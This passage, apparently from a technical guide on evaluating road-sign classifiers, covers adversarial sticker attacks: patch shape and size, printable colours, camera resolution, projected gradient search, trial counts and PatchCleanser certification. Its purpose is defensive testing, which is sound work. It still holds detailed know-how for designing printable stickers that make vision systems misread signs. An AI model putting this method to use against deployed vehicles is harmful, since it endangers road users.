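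There are thousands of such rectangles, but the proof needs only six larger ones, chosen so that every allowed rectangle fits inside at least one. A tester can do the same in inches, because every upright rectangle of up to 75 square inches that is at least 2 inches wide and at most 30 inches long fits inside one of four templates: 3 by 30, 4.5 by 25, 6.5 by 16.7 or 8.7 by 11.6 inches, turned either way. If no pattern in these templates defeats the system, no pattern in the smaller rectangles does either. The test is stricter than the 75-square-inch limit, since the largest template covers 112.5 square inches.

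*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports a similar effect for a model trained only on square patches. Of the other shapes with about the same area as the square, rectangles and lines lowered certified accuracy the most, although some of the rectangles were slightly larger than the square.

When a patch has no printed pattern, the attacker can choose only its shape and location. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) tested such patches on a pedestrian seen by an infrared camera. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time when a program chose both shape and location, and never when it chose neither. A plain black sticker on a road sign is similar, so testing only plain squares may miss failures that other shapes would cause.

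### One or two plain rectangles

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for plain black or white rectangles that would make a classifier misread different signs when placed at the same spot on each. They used one Street View image each of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. Their program overlaid the outlines to find the region common to all three, then searched it exhaustively for the best position. It tried every combination of width and height from 5% to 50% of the sign's size, in steps of 5%. The attacker could see only the classifier's outputs.

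The reported score for each size is the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers, not a success rate. A sign that the classifier still reads correctly appears to count as zero.

With a single black sticker, the score generally rose with size, from about 13 to 80. The highest score came from a sticker measuring 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions. On a 30-inch stop sign, that sticker would measure 12 by 15 inches and cover 24% of the face, so some of the effect may come from hiding the sign.

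With one white sticker, the score peaked at 43 at a size of 25% by 35% and fell to 19 at 50% by 50%. A tester who tries only the largest allowed sticker could therefore miss a smaller one that works better. Many sizes scored 31 or 32, as they would if the classifier misread one of the three signs with about 95% confidence and read the other two correctly. Even the best white sticker did not change how the classifier read the yield sign, perhaps because the middle of that sign is already white.

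The results also allow a comparison between one black sticker and two halves of the same total area.

| One sticker | Score | Two stickers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% × 50% | 54.1 | 10% × 50% each | 34.0 |
| 30% × 50% | 66.0 | 15% × 50% each | 43.6 |
| 40% × 50% | 80.2 | 20% × 50% each | 53.0 |
| 50% × 50% | 80.2 | 25% × 50% each | 55.2 |

Splitting the sticker lowered the score each time, but probably because of how the program searched for positions rather than because split stickers are less effective. Two halves placed side by side would look exactly like the whole, so a search over every pair of positions could not have scored lower. Either the program kept the stickers apart or it did not try every pair. The results for mixed colours also suggest that the search affected the scores, since the best score was 56 with the black sticker first and the white second, but 70 in the opposite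 order.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. Etim and Szefer used only three images, both to choose the sticker positions and to test them, so the results can't show that a position works on street signs in general. They tested one classifier, LISA-CNN, the small network from the first RP2 tests, and didn't print any stickers or photograph them on signs. The method is still useful as a simple first test, because it needs no access to the model's internals and a failure against a plain rectangle is easy to reproduce.

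### The same area in one block or several pieces

Experiments with optimised patterns give mixed results. In *PatchCleanser*, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. The proof has to check many more combinations of blanked areas for two patches, and a single wrong answer loses the guarantee, so the lower figure doesn't prove that two small patches fool the classifier more often.

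Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, tested four defended classifiers on ImageNet with one to four patches. One patch covering 2% or 3% of the image lowered every classifier's accuracy more than two or three 1% patches with the same total area. At a total of 4%, their own system, which filters out suspicious regions first, was 36.7% accurate against one large patch and 46.3% against four small ones. The other three classifiers did slightly worse against the four small patches; one, for example, was 31.2% accurate compared with 35.3% against the large patch. All the patches were in the corners of the photographs, so the attacker could not spread them over weak regions, which is the main reason to use several.

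Shrinking and copying one patch understates how effective several patches can be. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, attacked a person detector with one patch covering 20% of the box around each person, then with two copies covering 10% each. The attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to 51.4%. They attribute the drop to using a pattern optimised for a single patch.

When the pixels were instead optimised for each image, the attack's success rate against an ImageNet classifier rose with the number of patches, from 89.6% for one to 94.3% for two and 98.5% for four. The paper says the attacked region stayed fixed, but it also describes adding new regions to the first, so the total area may have grown. That growth could account for most of the increase, since *Area is all you need* (2023) concludes that total area explains more of a patch's effect than optimising it for a particular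 size.

A tester should run a new search for each number of stickers allowed, keeping the total area constant, and report the worst result.

### Whether training against one sticker protects against several

The worst arrangement of several stickers is harder to find than the worst position for one, so manufacturers would save effort if training against one sticker were enough. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that training against one can help. Its adversarial training method slides a grey rectangle over each picture to find where it most disrupts classification, then fills the rectangle there with an adversarial pattern. A faster version uses gradients to shortlist positions before trying the grey rectangle.

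One study trained LISA-CNN against a 7-by-7-pixel square in 32-by-32-pixel pictures. If a 30-inch stop sign fills the picture, the square is 6.6 inches wide and covers 5.8% of the sign's face. The study then tested classifiers on 40 pictures of stop signs attacked using RP2's mask, which consists of several small rectangles. The ordinary classifier read 25% of the attacked signs correctly, and the one trained against a single square read 90.5%. A classifier trained against faint changes to the whole picture, a more common method, read 42.5% correctly.

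So protection carried over from one rectangle to several, at least for this mask, but accuracy on clean signs of all types fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. The faster version kept 95.8% accuracy on clean signs but classified only 84% of the attacked ones correctly. The 90.5% came from the best of several training settings. Other settings with the same square gave 79% to 88.5%, and rectangles of 10 by 5 pixels, with almost the same area, gave 71% to 85%.

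The placement of the stickers is a larger weakness in Wu and colleagues' experiment. They reused the mask that RP2's inventors had drawn for an earlier copy of the network, so the attacker could not look for weak regions in the newly trained classifier. Rao's team showed how much placement can matter, even with a single patch.

Wu and colleagues also tested single patches larger than the one used in training. The attacker designed one pattern to cause a chosen wrong answer and placed it at random. The table shows the percentage of signs read correctly.

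| Patch's share of the picture | Ordinary training | Faint changes | One 7 × 7 square (faster version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 96.8 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 75.9 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| 10% | 58.6 | 70.2 | 88.4 |
| 15% | 40.7 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 33.1 | 51.1 | 72.3 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 40.8 | 58.7 |

Training a classifier against one square patch also helps against much larger patches, but it helps less as the patch grows. If a stop sign fills the picture, a patch covering 10% of the picture is about 90 square inches, slightly more than the 75 in the example. The classifier still misread 11.6% of signs with patches of that size. The patches were placed at random, and all the tests used image files.

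A detector that works against one patch can fail against several. In newer work, Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared programs that flag attacked pictures, using sets in which half the pictures were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Themis, designed for at most one patch, classified 97.7% of pictures correctly when there was one successful patch, 63.9% when there were two and 57.8% when there were four. It covers one suspicious region at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes, so the patches left uncovered can keep the answer wrong. SpaNN, which analyzes how active regions cluster across the whole picture, stayed at about 97% for all three numbers of patches, although it was trained only on single patches.

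Whether protection carries over therefore depends on how the defence works. GRAPHITE exploited a similar assumption in PatchGuard by using scattered masks. REAP's two-patch test can't settle this for road-sign detectors, because it doubled the total patch area as well as the number of patches.

Most research on provable defences still considers only one patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls this a popular setting and mainly uses it too, though its method can handle several patches if the defence it builds on can. A defence designed for road signs, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), assumes a single square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. On a 30-inch stop sign that fills the picture, the patch would be 22 square inches, less than a third of the 75 square inches in the example. A manufacturer that relies on such a proof, or on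 training against one sticker, would still have to test its system with the largest number of stickers the requirement allows, in positions chosen to fool that system.

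## Limit colours and fine detail to what can be printed

A program that searches for a sticker pattern works with screen colours, and no printer can reproduce all of them. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, while a printer puts inks on white paper or vinyl to absorb part of the light, so its strongest greens and blues are usually duller than a screen's. The printable gamut is the set of colours that a particular printer, ink and material can produce. When a design contains a colour outside the gamut, the printing software substitutes one at the gamut's edge. Two colours that differ on the screen can then look almost the same on paper, and any part of the pattern that relied on the difference disappears.

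Lighting and the camera change the colours again. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, reports that patches optimised only on a computer generally lose their effect once printed.

### The non-printability score

RP2 deals with printing through the NPS term in its objective. In the supplement to their paper, Eykholt and colleagues define the score as:

NPS(δ) = the sum, over each colour p in the pattern, of the product of |p − c| over all printable colours c

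Each colour is a set of three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 1, and |p − c| is the straight-line distance between two colours. If a pattern colour is on the printable list, one of the distances is zero, so the whole product is zero. Some later attacks use only the nearest printable colour. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, who printed patches on T-shirts to hide people from detectors, use this version:

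NPS = the sum, over each pixel in the patch, of the smallest |p − c|

If a printer can print only black and white, mid-grey (all three values at 0.5) is √(3 × 0.5²), or about 0.87, from both. The product of these distances is 0.75 and the nearest distance is 0.87, so the two versions roughly agree. They diverge as the list of printable colours grows. If the list has thirty colours, each 0.5 away from the pattern's colour, the nearest distance is 0.5, which is a large error, but the product is 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth. A search that adds this product to a classification loss of 0.1 or more will in effect treat the colour as printable.

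The product can also wrongly increase when a printer gains a colour. Pure red is 1 away from black and 1.41 away from white, so its product is 1.41 for a printer that has only those two colours. Adding cyan, which is 1.73 away from red, raises the product to 2.45.

Papers also count pixels differently. RP2 counts each distinct colour once, so a colour adds the same amount to the score whether it appears in one pixel or fills the background. Tan and colleagues add up the scores of all the pixels, and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) averages them. The table shows the scores for a plain mid-grey patch of 300 by 300 pixels.

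| Version of the score | Black and white printer | Thirty colours, each 0.5 away |
|---|---|---|
| Product, each distinct colour counted once | 0.75 | 0.0000000009 |
| Nearest colour, summed over pixels | 77,900 | 45,000 |
| Nearest colour, averaged over pixels | 0.87 | 0.5 |

Attacks have long used NPS to guide their searches. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), for example, combines it with a penalty on noisy patterns. Like other penalties, NPS works poorly as a pass-or-fail limit. A maximum score of 0.01 can't be interpreted without the formula and the list of printable colours. Even then, an average of 0.01 could come from a patch in which every pixel is slightly off, or from one in which 1% of the pixels are a full unit away from any printable colour. Distances between red, green and blue values also match visible differences only loosely.

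Tan and colleagues compared the distribution of hues in their patches before and after printing. The similarity was 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They credit NPS with greatly reducing the colour loss, but all three patches used it, so there was no patch without it for comparison. Comparing hues also ignores how strong and how light the colours are, which printing often changes most.

### Measure the printer instead

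A tester can replace the score with a rule about individual colours:

1. Print a chart of colours on the printer and material that will produce the stickers.
2. Measure the colour of each square on the printed chart.
3. Require every colour in a pattern to lie within a stated distance of a measured colour, for example a Delta E 2000 of 5.

Delta E 2000 is a standard formula for how different two colours look to a person, based on their lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue. A difference of about 1 is barely visible. The formula models human vision, so a camera may distinguish two inks that look identical to people. Its advantage is that ordinary colour instruments report it, so two laboratories can compare their readings.

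The allowed distance has to suit the spacing of the colours on the chart. A chart of 216 colours allows six levels each of red, green and blue. Neighbouring dark greys on it would be about 17 units apart if the printer reproduced them exactly, so a grey halfway between them would be 8 or 9 units from both. A limit of 5 would reject this grey although the printer can produce it. To avoid this, the tester can use a finer chart, or print the disputed colour and measure it.

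Attackers already take similar measurements. Tan and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it with a phone and reduced the result to 30 colours. *TRAP* photographs a printed colour board and trains a small neural network to predict how each screen colour will look to the camera. These photographs include the effects of the camera and the room's lighting. That helps an attacker who will use the same camera, but a requirement needs measurements that others can reproduce.

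### What a measured gamut did to attack success

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera tested whether restricting an attacker to measured colours makes the attack weaker. They studied decals on vehicle roofs seen from drones, not road signs. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, used markers in the corners to straighten the scan, and measured the colour of each square.

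The printed colours differed from the requested ones by a median Delta E 2000 of 14.4, and by 24.9 or more for one colour in twenty. Average chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, so the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than those the design program used.

The team then designed two kinds of decal that differed only in the colours available. One used evenly spaced screen colours (the "colour cube") and the other used the measured colours. Half of the colours in the cube decal were at least 8.0 units from any colour the printer could produce, while the median distance for the measured-colour decal was zero. They generated each kind three times, from different random starting points, and tested the decals in a simulated city.

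Most of the models do segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image, for example as "vehicle" or "road". The last four in the table are detectors, which draw boxes around objects. Each figure is the percentage of vehicles that the model found in the clean image but not in the one with the decal, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Colour cube | Measured colours | Ranges of the three runs |
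|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5 | 77.5 | Separate |
| FCN-R50 | 18.7 | 21.3 | Overlap |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6 | 14.7 | Separate |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.0 | 6.0 | Overlap |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.7 | 3.5 | Overlap |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Separate |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 55.3 | 43.4 | Separate |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a parked car" | 53.6 | 41.4 | Separate |
| RetinaNet | 5.4 | 5.1 | Overlap |
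| Faster R-CNN | 3.4 | 2.7 | Barely separate |
| FCOS | 6.6 | 5.6 | Separate |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2 | 4.4 | Separate |

Limiting the colours strengthened the attack on three models, weakened it on CLIPSeg and two of the detectors, and made no clear difference on the rest. The largest increase was on a model that found only 27% of the vehicles in clean images, so it matters less than it seems to. The detectors are the models most similar to the systems that read signs, and neither kind of decal had much effect on them. An ordinary decal without an optimised pattern already made them miss 1% to 5% of the vehicles.

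The specific colours in a palette seem to matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are. Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0 to see whether measured colours help because they are duller or because there are fewer of them. Raising the chroma of the eight measured colours to about the level of the colour cube lowered the success rate only from 15.1% to between 14.2% and 14.6%, and varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. But three palettes with random hues, and about the same number of colours, lightness and chroma as the measured set, gave 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The team ran each palette only once and has no explanation for the effect. A tester can't assume that a dull palette is safe, or that results with one printer's colours will hold for another's.

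#### The printed test

The team printed the decal with measured colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs where the scaled distance fell within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time, both with and without the decal.

Zero successes in 21 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't rule out the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. If that prediction were correct, 21 failures in a row would still occur about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one attempt raises the upper limit to about 35%. The team left the session's one success out of the calculation because it came from closer than the simulated range.

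The team also couldn't use the photographs to test the result that depended most on colour, because the segmentation model outlined the toy vehicles too poorly even without a decal. They didn't print the cube decal, so it is unknown how much of its effect it would have lost when printed.

### Pale patterns and colour errors

A requirement could also limit how much a pattern's brightness varies, for example to exclude stickers that stand out. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) designed patches under a penalty that pulls every colour towards white. The patches measured 70 by 70 pixels on 224 by 224 photographs, about 10% of the image, and targeted a general-purpose classifier. Shao then altered the finished patches in several ways. "Drift" simulates printing errors by adding random noise to the colour values, limited to the stated percentage of each value. The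 table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Brightness range | Unaltered | Same shift everywhere | 10% drift | 15% drift | 20% drift | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1.0) | 89.4 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 47.8 |
| 0.35 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 84.2 | 77.6 | 67.2 | 22.7 |
| 0.24 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 43.2 | 27.3 | 10.1 |

Removing 65% of the brightness range did not weaken the attack, so a rule that allows only pale stickers gives little protection by itself. Pale patches do depend more on accurate printing. At 20% colour drift, the full-range patch lost 6 percentage points and the palest lost 47. Shao concludes that patches tolerate colour errors well. This is true of the full-range patch and of small errors, but not of the palest patch at 15% drift or more.

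Real printing errors probably fall between two of these tests. A printer reproduces the same requested colour in much the same way each time, so its errors are less random than drift. But it changes vivid colours more than dull ones, so the shift isn't the same everywhere. Shao also printed some patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, but reports only example predictions and no success rate.

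Blur reduced the patches' success far more than any colour change did. Even the full-range patch lost nearly half its success when a filter spread each pixel slightly over its neighbours, so it had relied heavily on fine texture.

### How fine a detail can the camera see?

A camera needs at least two pixels to record a pair of stripes, one light and one dark. If the pair is narrower, each pixel averages parts of both stripes and the pattern fades towards a single colour, or sometimes turns into a false, coarser pattern. For a sign that is W wide and appears w pixels wide in the image:

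narrowest visible pair of stripes = 2 × W ÷ w

When a 30-inch stop sign appears 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.94 inches (24 mm) of the sign. The narrowest visible pair of stripes is therefore about 1.9 inches (48 mm) wide, with one pixel per stripe.

Shrestha and colleagues use a related formula to remove useless detail while the program is still designing a pattern. If the design has R pixels across a width of s, and each camera pixel covers a length g on the surface, then:

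design pixels per camera pixel = R × g ÷ s

For a design 256 pixels wide that fills the same stop sign, this gives 256 × 0.94 ÷ 30, or about 8. The camera merges each 8-by-8 block of design pixels into one, so the program blurs the design by a matching amount before testing it. Tan and colleagues similarly blur the patch more when the person wearing it is farther away.

The limit changes as the car approaches. A sign's width in pixels equals f × W ÷ d, where d is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Substituting this into the first formula gives 2 × d ÷ f, so the narrowest visible pair depends on the distance and the camera but not on the size of the sign. The table assumes a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

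| Distance | Width of a 30-inch sign | Sign covered by one pixel | Narrowest visible pair of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 305 pixels | 2.5 mm | 5 mm |
| 25 m | 61 pixels | 12.5 mm | 25 mm |
| 48 m | 32 pixels | 24 mm | 48 mm |

The minimum feature width of half an inch (13 mm) in the example at the start is roughly the narrowest this camera can resolve at 25 metres. At 5 metres, the camera could resolve features a fifth as wide. To exclude only detail the camera can't resolve, a tester has to calculate the limit for the shortest distance in the test. A limit calculated for the longest distance also excludes patterns that could work during the last part of the approach.

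Some classifiers resize every cropped sign to 32 by 32 pixels, so the smallest detail they can detect on a 30-inch sign is about an inch, even when the car is right in front of it. A manufacturer knows its network's input size and can use it in the calculation, but an outside tester usually knows only the camera's resolution.

The limits on colour and detail also depend on each other. Newspapers print grey photographs with black ink by varying the size of small dots, and a sticker can do the same. If a sign is 32 pixels wide in the camera image, each pixel covers about three and a half squares of a half-inch black and white checkerboard, so the checkerboard appears grey. A rule that allows only black and white therefore also allows every shade of grey, unless it sets a minimum width for each feature. The tester should also measure colours over an area of stated size, because most printed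 colours are made of small dots.

### The sign's own colours, by day and by night

Road signs must meet colour specifications, which give a tester fixed colours to compare a sticker with and a tested way to measure them. The US rules, in an appendix published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2024), define each colour as a four-sided area on a standard chart of hue and saturation. They also limit the luminance factor, which is how much light a surface reflects compared with a perfect matt white one. The European standard for fixed signs, EN 12899-1, also covers reflective sheeting, according to SIST's *Fixed, vertical road traffic signs* (2008). Product approvals from DIBt, the German construction authority, give the standard's colour areas, with red in *European Technical Assessment ETA-13/0248* (2018) and white in *ETA-16/0579*.

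| Specification | Luminance factor of red | Luminance factor of white | Extent of the white area on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, sheeting types I, II, III and VI | 2.5% to 12% | At least 27% | x from 0.274 to 0.368, y from 0.300 to 0.393 |
| Europe, class CR2 | At least 3% | At least 35% | x from 0.295 to 0.335, y from 0.315 to 0.355 |

The US area for white is about six times as large as the European one, and a US sign's red may reflect from 2.5% to 12% of the light. Two legal stop signs can therefore differ visibly, and a sticker that blends into one may stand out on the other. The limits also vary with the type of sheeting, and Lindley and Furst note in an FHWA memo that the table of luminance factors omits some newer types. A test report should state the sign's sheeting type and measured colours.

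The US appendix also specifies that colours are measured in a standard daylight (D65), for a standard observer, with an angle of 45 degrees between the light and the instrument. A requirement can adopt the same conditions for sticker colours. FHWA uses different colour areas at night because it assumes a yellower light source.

#### An ordinary sticker in headlights

Sign sheeting is retroreflective, meaning that it sends light back towards its source, so much of the light from headlights returns towards the car. Paper and ordinary vinyl scatter light in all directions. UNECE's *Regulation No 104*, a United Nations vehicle regulation, defines the measure of retroreflection as the brightness of a surface divided by the light falling on it, in candelas per lux per square metre. A perfect matt white surface has a value of 1/π, or about 0.32.

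Road agencies in the United States must keep their signs above minimum levels of retroreflectivity, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Sign Retroreflectivity* page. For white-on-red signs, the minimum is 35 for the white and 7 for the red, and the white must be at least three times as bright as the red. For the white of a speed limit sign, the minimum is 50.

In headlights, the red on the most worn acceptable stop sign looks about 22 times as bright as perfect white paper, and the letters look about 110 times as bright. A camera that sets its exposure for the sign will record almost every colour on an ordinary sticker as near black, so the printed pattern largely disappears and leaves a dark shape. Street lighting reduces the difference because both surfaces scatter it towards the camera in the ordinary way.

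At night, an optimised colour pattern may therefore do little more than a plain black sticker of the same shape. A black sticker could still be harmful because it can hide part of the sign, and Etim and Szefer found that plain black rectangles fooled a small classifier in daytime images. A system that passes with coloured stickers in daylight still needs a night test, in which outline and position matter more than colour.

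An attacker could also print on retroreflective material. DIBt's *European Technical Assessment ETA-16/0581* (2016) describes sheeting that sign makers print digitally and meets the European colour areas. A pattern on such sheeting would remain visible in headlights. The material costs more and is harder to find than office paper, so a requirement might reasonably exclude it, but the exclusion has to be explicit because "printed sticker" covers both materials and they behave very differently after dark.

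### Black and white, a measured gamut or any colour

| Setting | What the tester checks | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white only | Two colours and a minimum feature width | All coloured stickers |
| Measured gamut | Each colour against a printed chart | Colours from other printers, paints and coloured sheeting |
| Any colour | Nothing | No colour, though the material still needs a limit |

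Allowing only black and white stickers is the easiest rule to check, and the resulting test isn't trivial for a system to pass. Eykholt's team put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and McAfee put a strip of black tape on a white speed limit sign. But a system that resists every such sticker could still fail against a red or blue one, and a vandal could use a colour printer.

A measured gamut is more realistic because it contains the colours that one real printer can produce. However, an attacker may have a different printer, so the limit could exclude colours they can print. Materials in some colours that an office printer can't produce are also easy to buy. The FHWA appendix lists fluorescent orange, pink and yellow-green among its sign materials, and anyone can cut a shape out of coloured vinyl.

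The cautious choice for a defender is to allow any colour. This setting includes every sticker allowed in the other two, so a system that withstands all of them is safe whatever the attacker prints on. It may also be the hardest to pass. In the drone study, an unrestricted decal made SegFormer-B0 miss 26.5% of vehicles, compared with 12.7% for the printable one. The unrestricted decal could also use fine detail and any design, so colour explains only part of the gap.

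Under the "any colour" setting, a system may fail against a pattern that nobody could print, and its manufacturer could fairly object. The tester can answer this objection by repeating the search with measured colours and reporting both results. The setting should also allow only colours that a surface could have in the light of the scene, which rules out a patch at full brightness on a shaded sign.

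The other drawback is that a larger set of colours is harder to search, just as larger or more numerous stickers are. In the drone study, decals with measured colours beat the cube decals on three models, so a tester who searched only with vivid colours would have underestimated the threat to those models. It is safer to run separate searches with black and white, with measured colours and with no colour limit, and to count the most harmful sticker from any of them. Tests on a real sign need a measured chart in any case, because the tester has to print the stickers.

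## Test a system against the limits: searching for a failure and proving there is none

Once the limits are stated, a tester can search for an admissible sticker that makes the system fail, or try to prove that no admissible sticker can do so on a given picture of a sign. Finding such a sticker proves that the system can fail, and anyone can repeat the test with it. If the search finds none, a longer or better search might still succeed. A proof covers every admissible sticker, but most published proofs concern small admissible sets, usually limited to a single square covering 3% of the picture or less.

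*PatchCleanser* compares the two in an experiment. The team attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a quick search and then a longer one. The table gives the percentage of photographs that an ordinary classifier and a defended one each still classified correctly.

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Defended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 100 steps at one random position | 1.7 | 77.2 |
| Search, 200 steps at each of ten random positions | 0 | 69.9 |
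| Proof against every patch | 0 | 63.6 |

The longer search lowered the defended classifier's accuracy by another 7.3 points. The proof shows that no patch within the same limits can lower it below 63.6% on these photographs. For another 6.3% of the photographs, the search found no working patch, but the proof didn't rule one out. Both searches designed their patches on the ordinary classifier, so a search aimed at the defence itself might have found working patches for some of these photographs.

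### How to run the search

A search that uses penalties, as RP2 does, can end with a sticker outside the limits. To keep to hard limits, the program corrects the sticker after every step, which programmers call projection:

1. Place an admissible sticker at a random permitted position, with a random pattern.
2. Calculate the gradient, averaged over a sample of views as in EOT, and change the pattern slightly in the direction that does the most harm.
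3. Project the sticker back into the admissible set by replacing it with a nearby one that meets every limit.
4. Test the projected sticker, and save it if it is the most harmful so far.
5. After a set number of steps, start again with another position and pattern.

For the 30-inch stop sign, the projection could work like this:

| Limit | Correction after each step |
|---|---|
| One rectangle of at most 75 square inches | Shrink the rectangle if it is too large |
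| Off the legend | Move the rectangle the shortest distance that clears the letters |
| No detail narrower than half an inch | Divide the pattern into half-inch cells and give each its average colour |
| Measured colours only | Give each cell the nearest colour on the printed chart |

The program has to correct the detail before the colours, because averaging black and white areas gives grey. Rounding the colours can stop the search from making progress. If only black (0) and white (1) are allowed and a step raises a cell from 0.10 to 0.13, rounding turns it back to black and the change is lost. The program can avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy of the sticker, where small changes add up, and rounding only the version it tests.

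The number of starts and positions matters because a gradient search improves the sticker it starts with and may miss a much more effective one elsewhere on the sign. When Rao and colleagues moved the patch, most of the failures they found had not appeared at the preset position. A practical rule is to keep doubling the number of starts until the worst result stops changing.

The search should attack the complete system, including any defence. *PatchCleanser* reports that two early defences that tried to remove patches were ineffective once an attacker knew how they worked. Defences often contain a step without a useful gradient, such as a majority vote. The attacker can instead optimise the sticker using the average loss over all the answers that go into the vote, then test each finished sticker on the real system.

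Three controls help the tester interpret the result:

- the clean sign, photographed in the same views;
- an unoptimised sticker of the same size, shape and position, either plain or with the cells of the optimised pattern shuffled;
- an ordinary classifier that is known to be vulnerable, attacked with the same search.

Suppose a system misreads the clean sign in 2% of views, the sign with a plain sticker in 12% and the sign with the optimised sticker in 40%. Covering part of the sign accounts for 10 percentage points, and the pattern for another 28. The plain sticker is also within the limits, so its failures count against the system too. If the search can't fool even the ordinary classifier, the search is probably faulty, and a good result for the tested system is weak evidence that it can resist such stickers.

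### What 299 trials without a failure establish

After the search, the tester can try the worst sticker in new scenes. If it succeeds in a share p of all scenes, the probability of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% when n reaches 299:

0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.0500… and 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

So 299 trials without a failure of the system show, with 95% confidence, that this sticker succeeds in less than 1% of scenes.

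| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one failure occurs, the tester needs 473 trials in total to support the same 1% claim. The trials must be independent draws from the stated viewing conditions. Three hundred frames from one drive don't count as 300 trials, because neighbouring frames look alike. Each trial should be a separate approach to the sign. If the manufacturer changes the system after a failure and repeats the test in the same scenes, the calculation no longer holds, because the changes may work only in those scenes.

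The bound applies to one fixed attack. A different sticker could succeed in every scene, and testing the first one in more scenes would not reveal this. Claiming that 20 stickers all succeed in less than 1% of scenes takes 597 trials per sticker, because each extra sticker adds another chance of a misleading result.

Testing random stickers doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker needs only one that works. A 75-square-inch sticker contains 300 half-inch cells, which allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns in black and white alone. If 299 random patterns all fail to fool the system, fewer than 1% of patterns probably work, but that could still be as many as 2 × 10⁸⁸.

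### How double masking proves a result

The defence in *PatchCleanser*, called double masking, hides the patch without knowing where it is. It uses a set of masks that each blank one square of the picture. The set must be large enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely.

For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a picture of 32 by 32, a set of 36 blanking masks is enough. Each one is 9 pixels wide, and they form a grid of six rows and six columns that begin at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. The one that begins at pixel 5 covers pixels 5 to 13, so it hides any 5-pixel patch that begins at pixels 5 to 9. A patch that begins at pixel 10 falls under the next one. In general:

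width of blanking mask = width of patch + spacing − 1

Using fewer blanking masks saves time, but they have to be larger and hide more of the sign.

The defended system reads a picture as follows:

1. It blanks each of the 36 squares in turn and classifies the results. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each blanked picture whose answer differs from the most common one. It blanks a second square in that picture, trying all 36. If the answer never changes, the system returns it.
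3. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the most common answer.

To certify a picture, the tester takes a clean copy with a known label and blanks every pair of squares, one pair at a time. There are 666 combinations: 36 × 35 ÷ 2 = 630 pairs of different squares, plus 36 cases in which both masks cover the same square. If the classifier gives the correct answer for all of them, no patch of the stated size can change the system's answer.

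To see why, suppose that all 666 answers for a clean stop sign are "stop" and someone then adds a sticker. One of the blanking masks, A, hides the sticker. With A in place, the picture is identical to the clean picture with A in place. The classifier therefore answers "stop", and continues to do so whichever second square the system blanks. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

- The 36 first answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because A gives "stop".
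- If another blanking mask, B, produces a wrong minority answer, the system also tries B together with A. That pair gives "stop", so the system rejects B's answer.
- If "stop" is in the minority, A's answer passes the second check, because every pair that includes A gives "stop". The system returns it before it can fall back on the most common answer.

Even if the classifier labels all the other 35 blanked pictures "speed limit 45", the system returns "stop". This argument holds regardless of how the attacker chose the pattern or what the attacker knows. It applies only up to a maximum patch size, because a larger sticker may not fit under any single blanking mask.

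The tester can't certify a picture from the road in this way, because its correct label is unknown. So certified accuracy is an estimate of how often the guarantee will hold for new pictures. For example, a certified accuracy of 60% on 2,000 pictures has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. The proof covers every sticker within the limits on the tested pictures, whereas the 299 trials cover new scenes but only one attack.

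The most accurate version of the PatchCleanser defence, which uses 36 blanking masks, took 0.67 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card, compared with 0.017 seconds for the undefended classifier. A car at 25 mph travels 7.5 metres in 0.67 seconds. Using four larger masks reduced the time to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. The PatchCleanser paper suggests defending only some frames of a video, or using several graphics cards at once.

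### Why traffic signs are hard to certify

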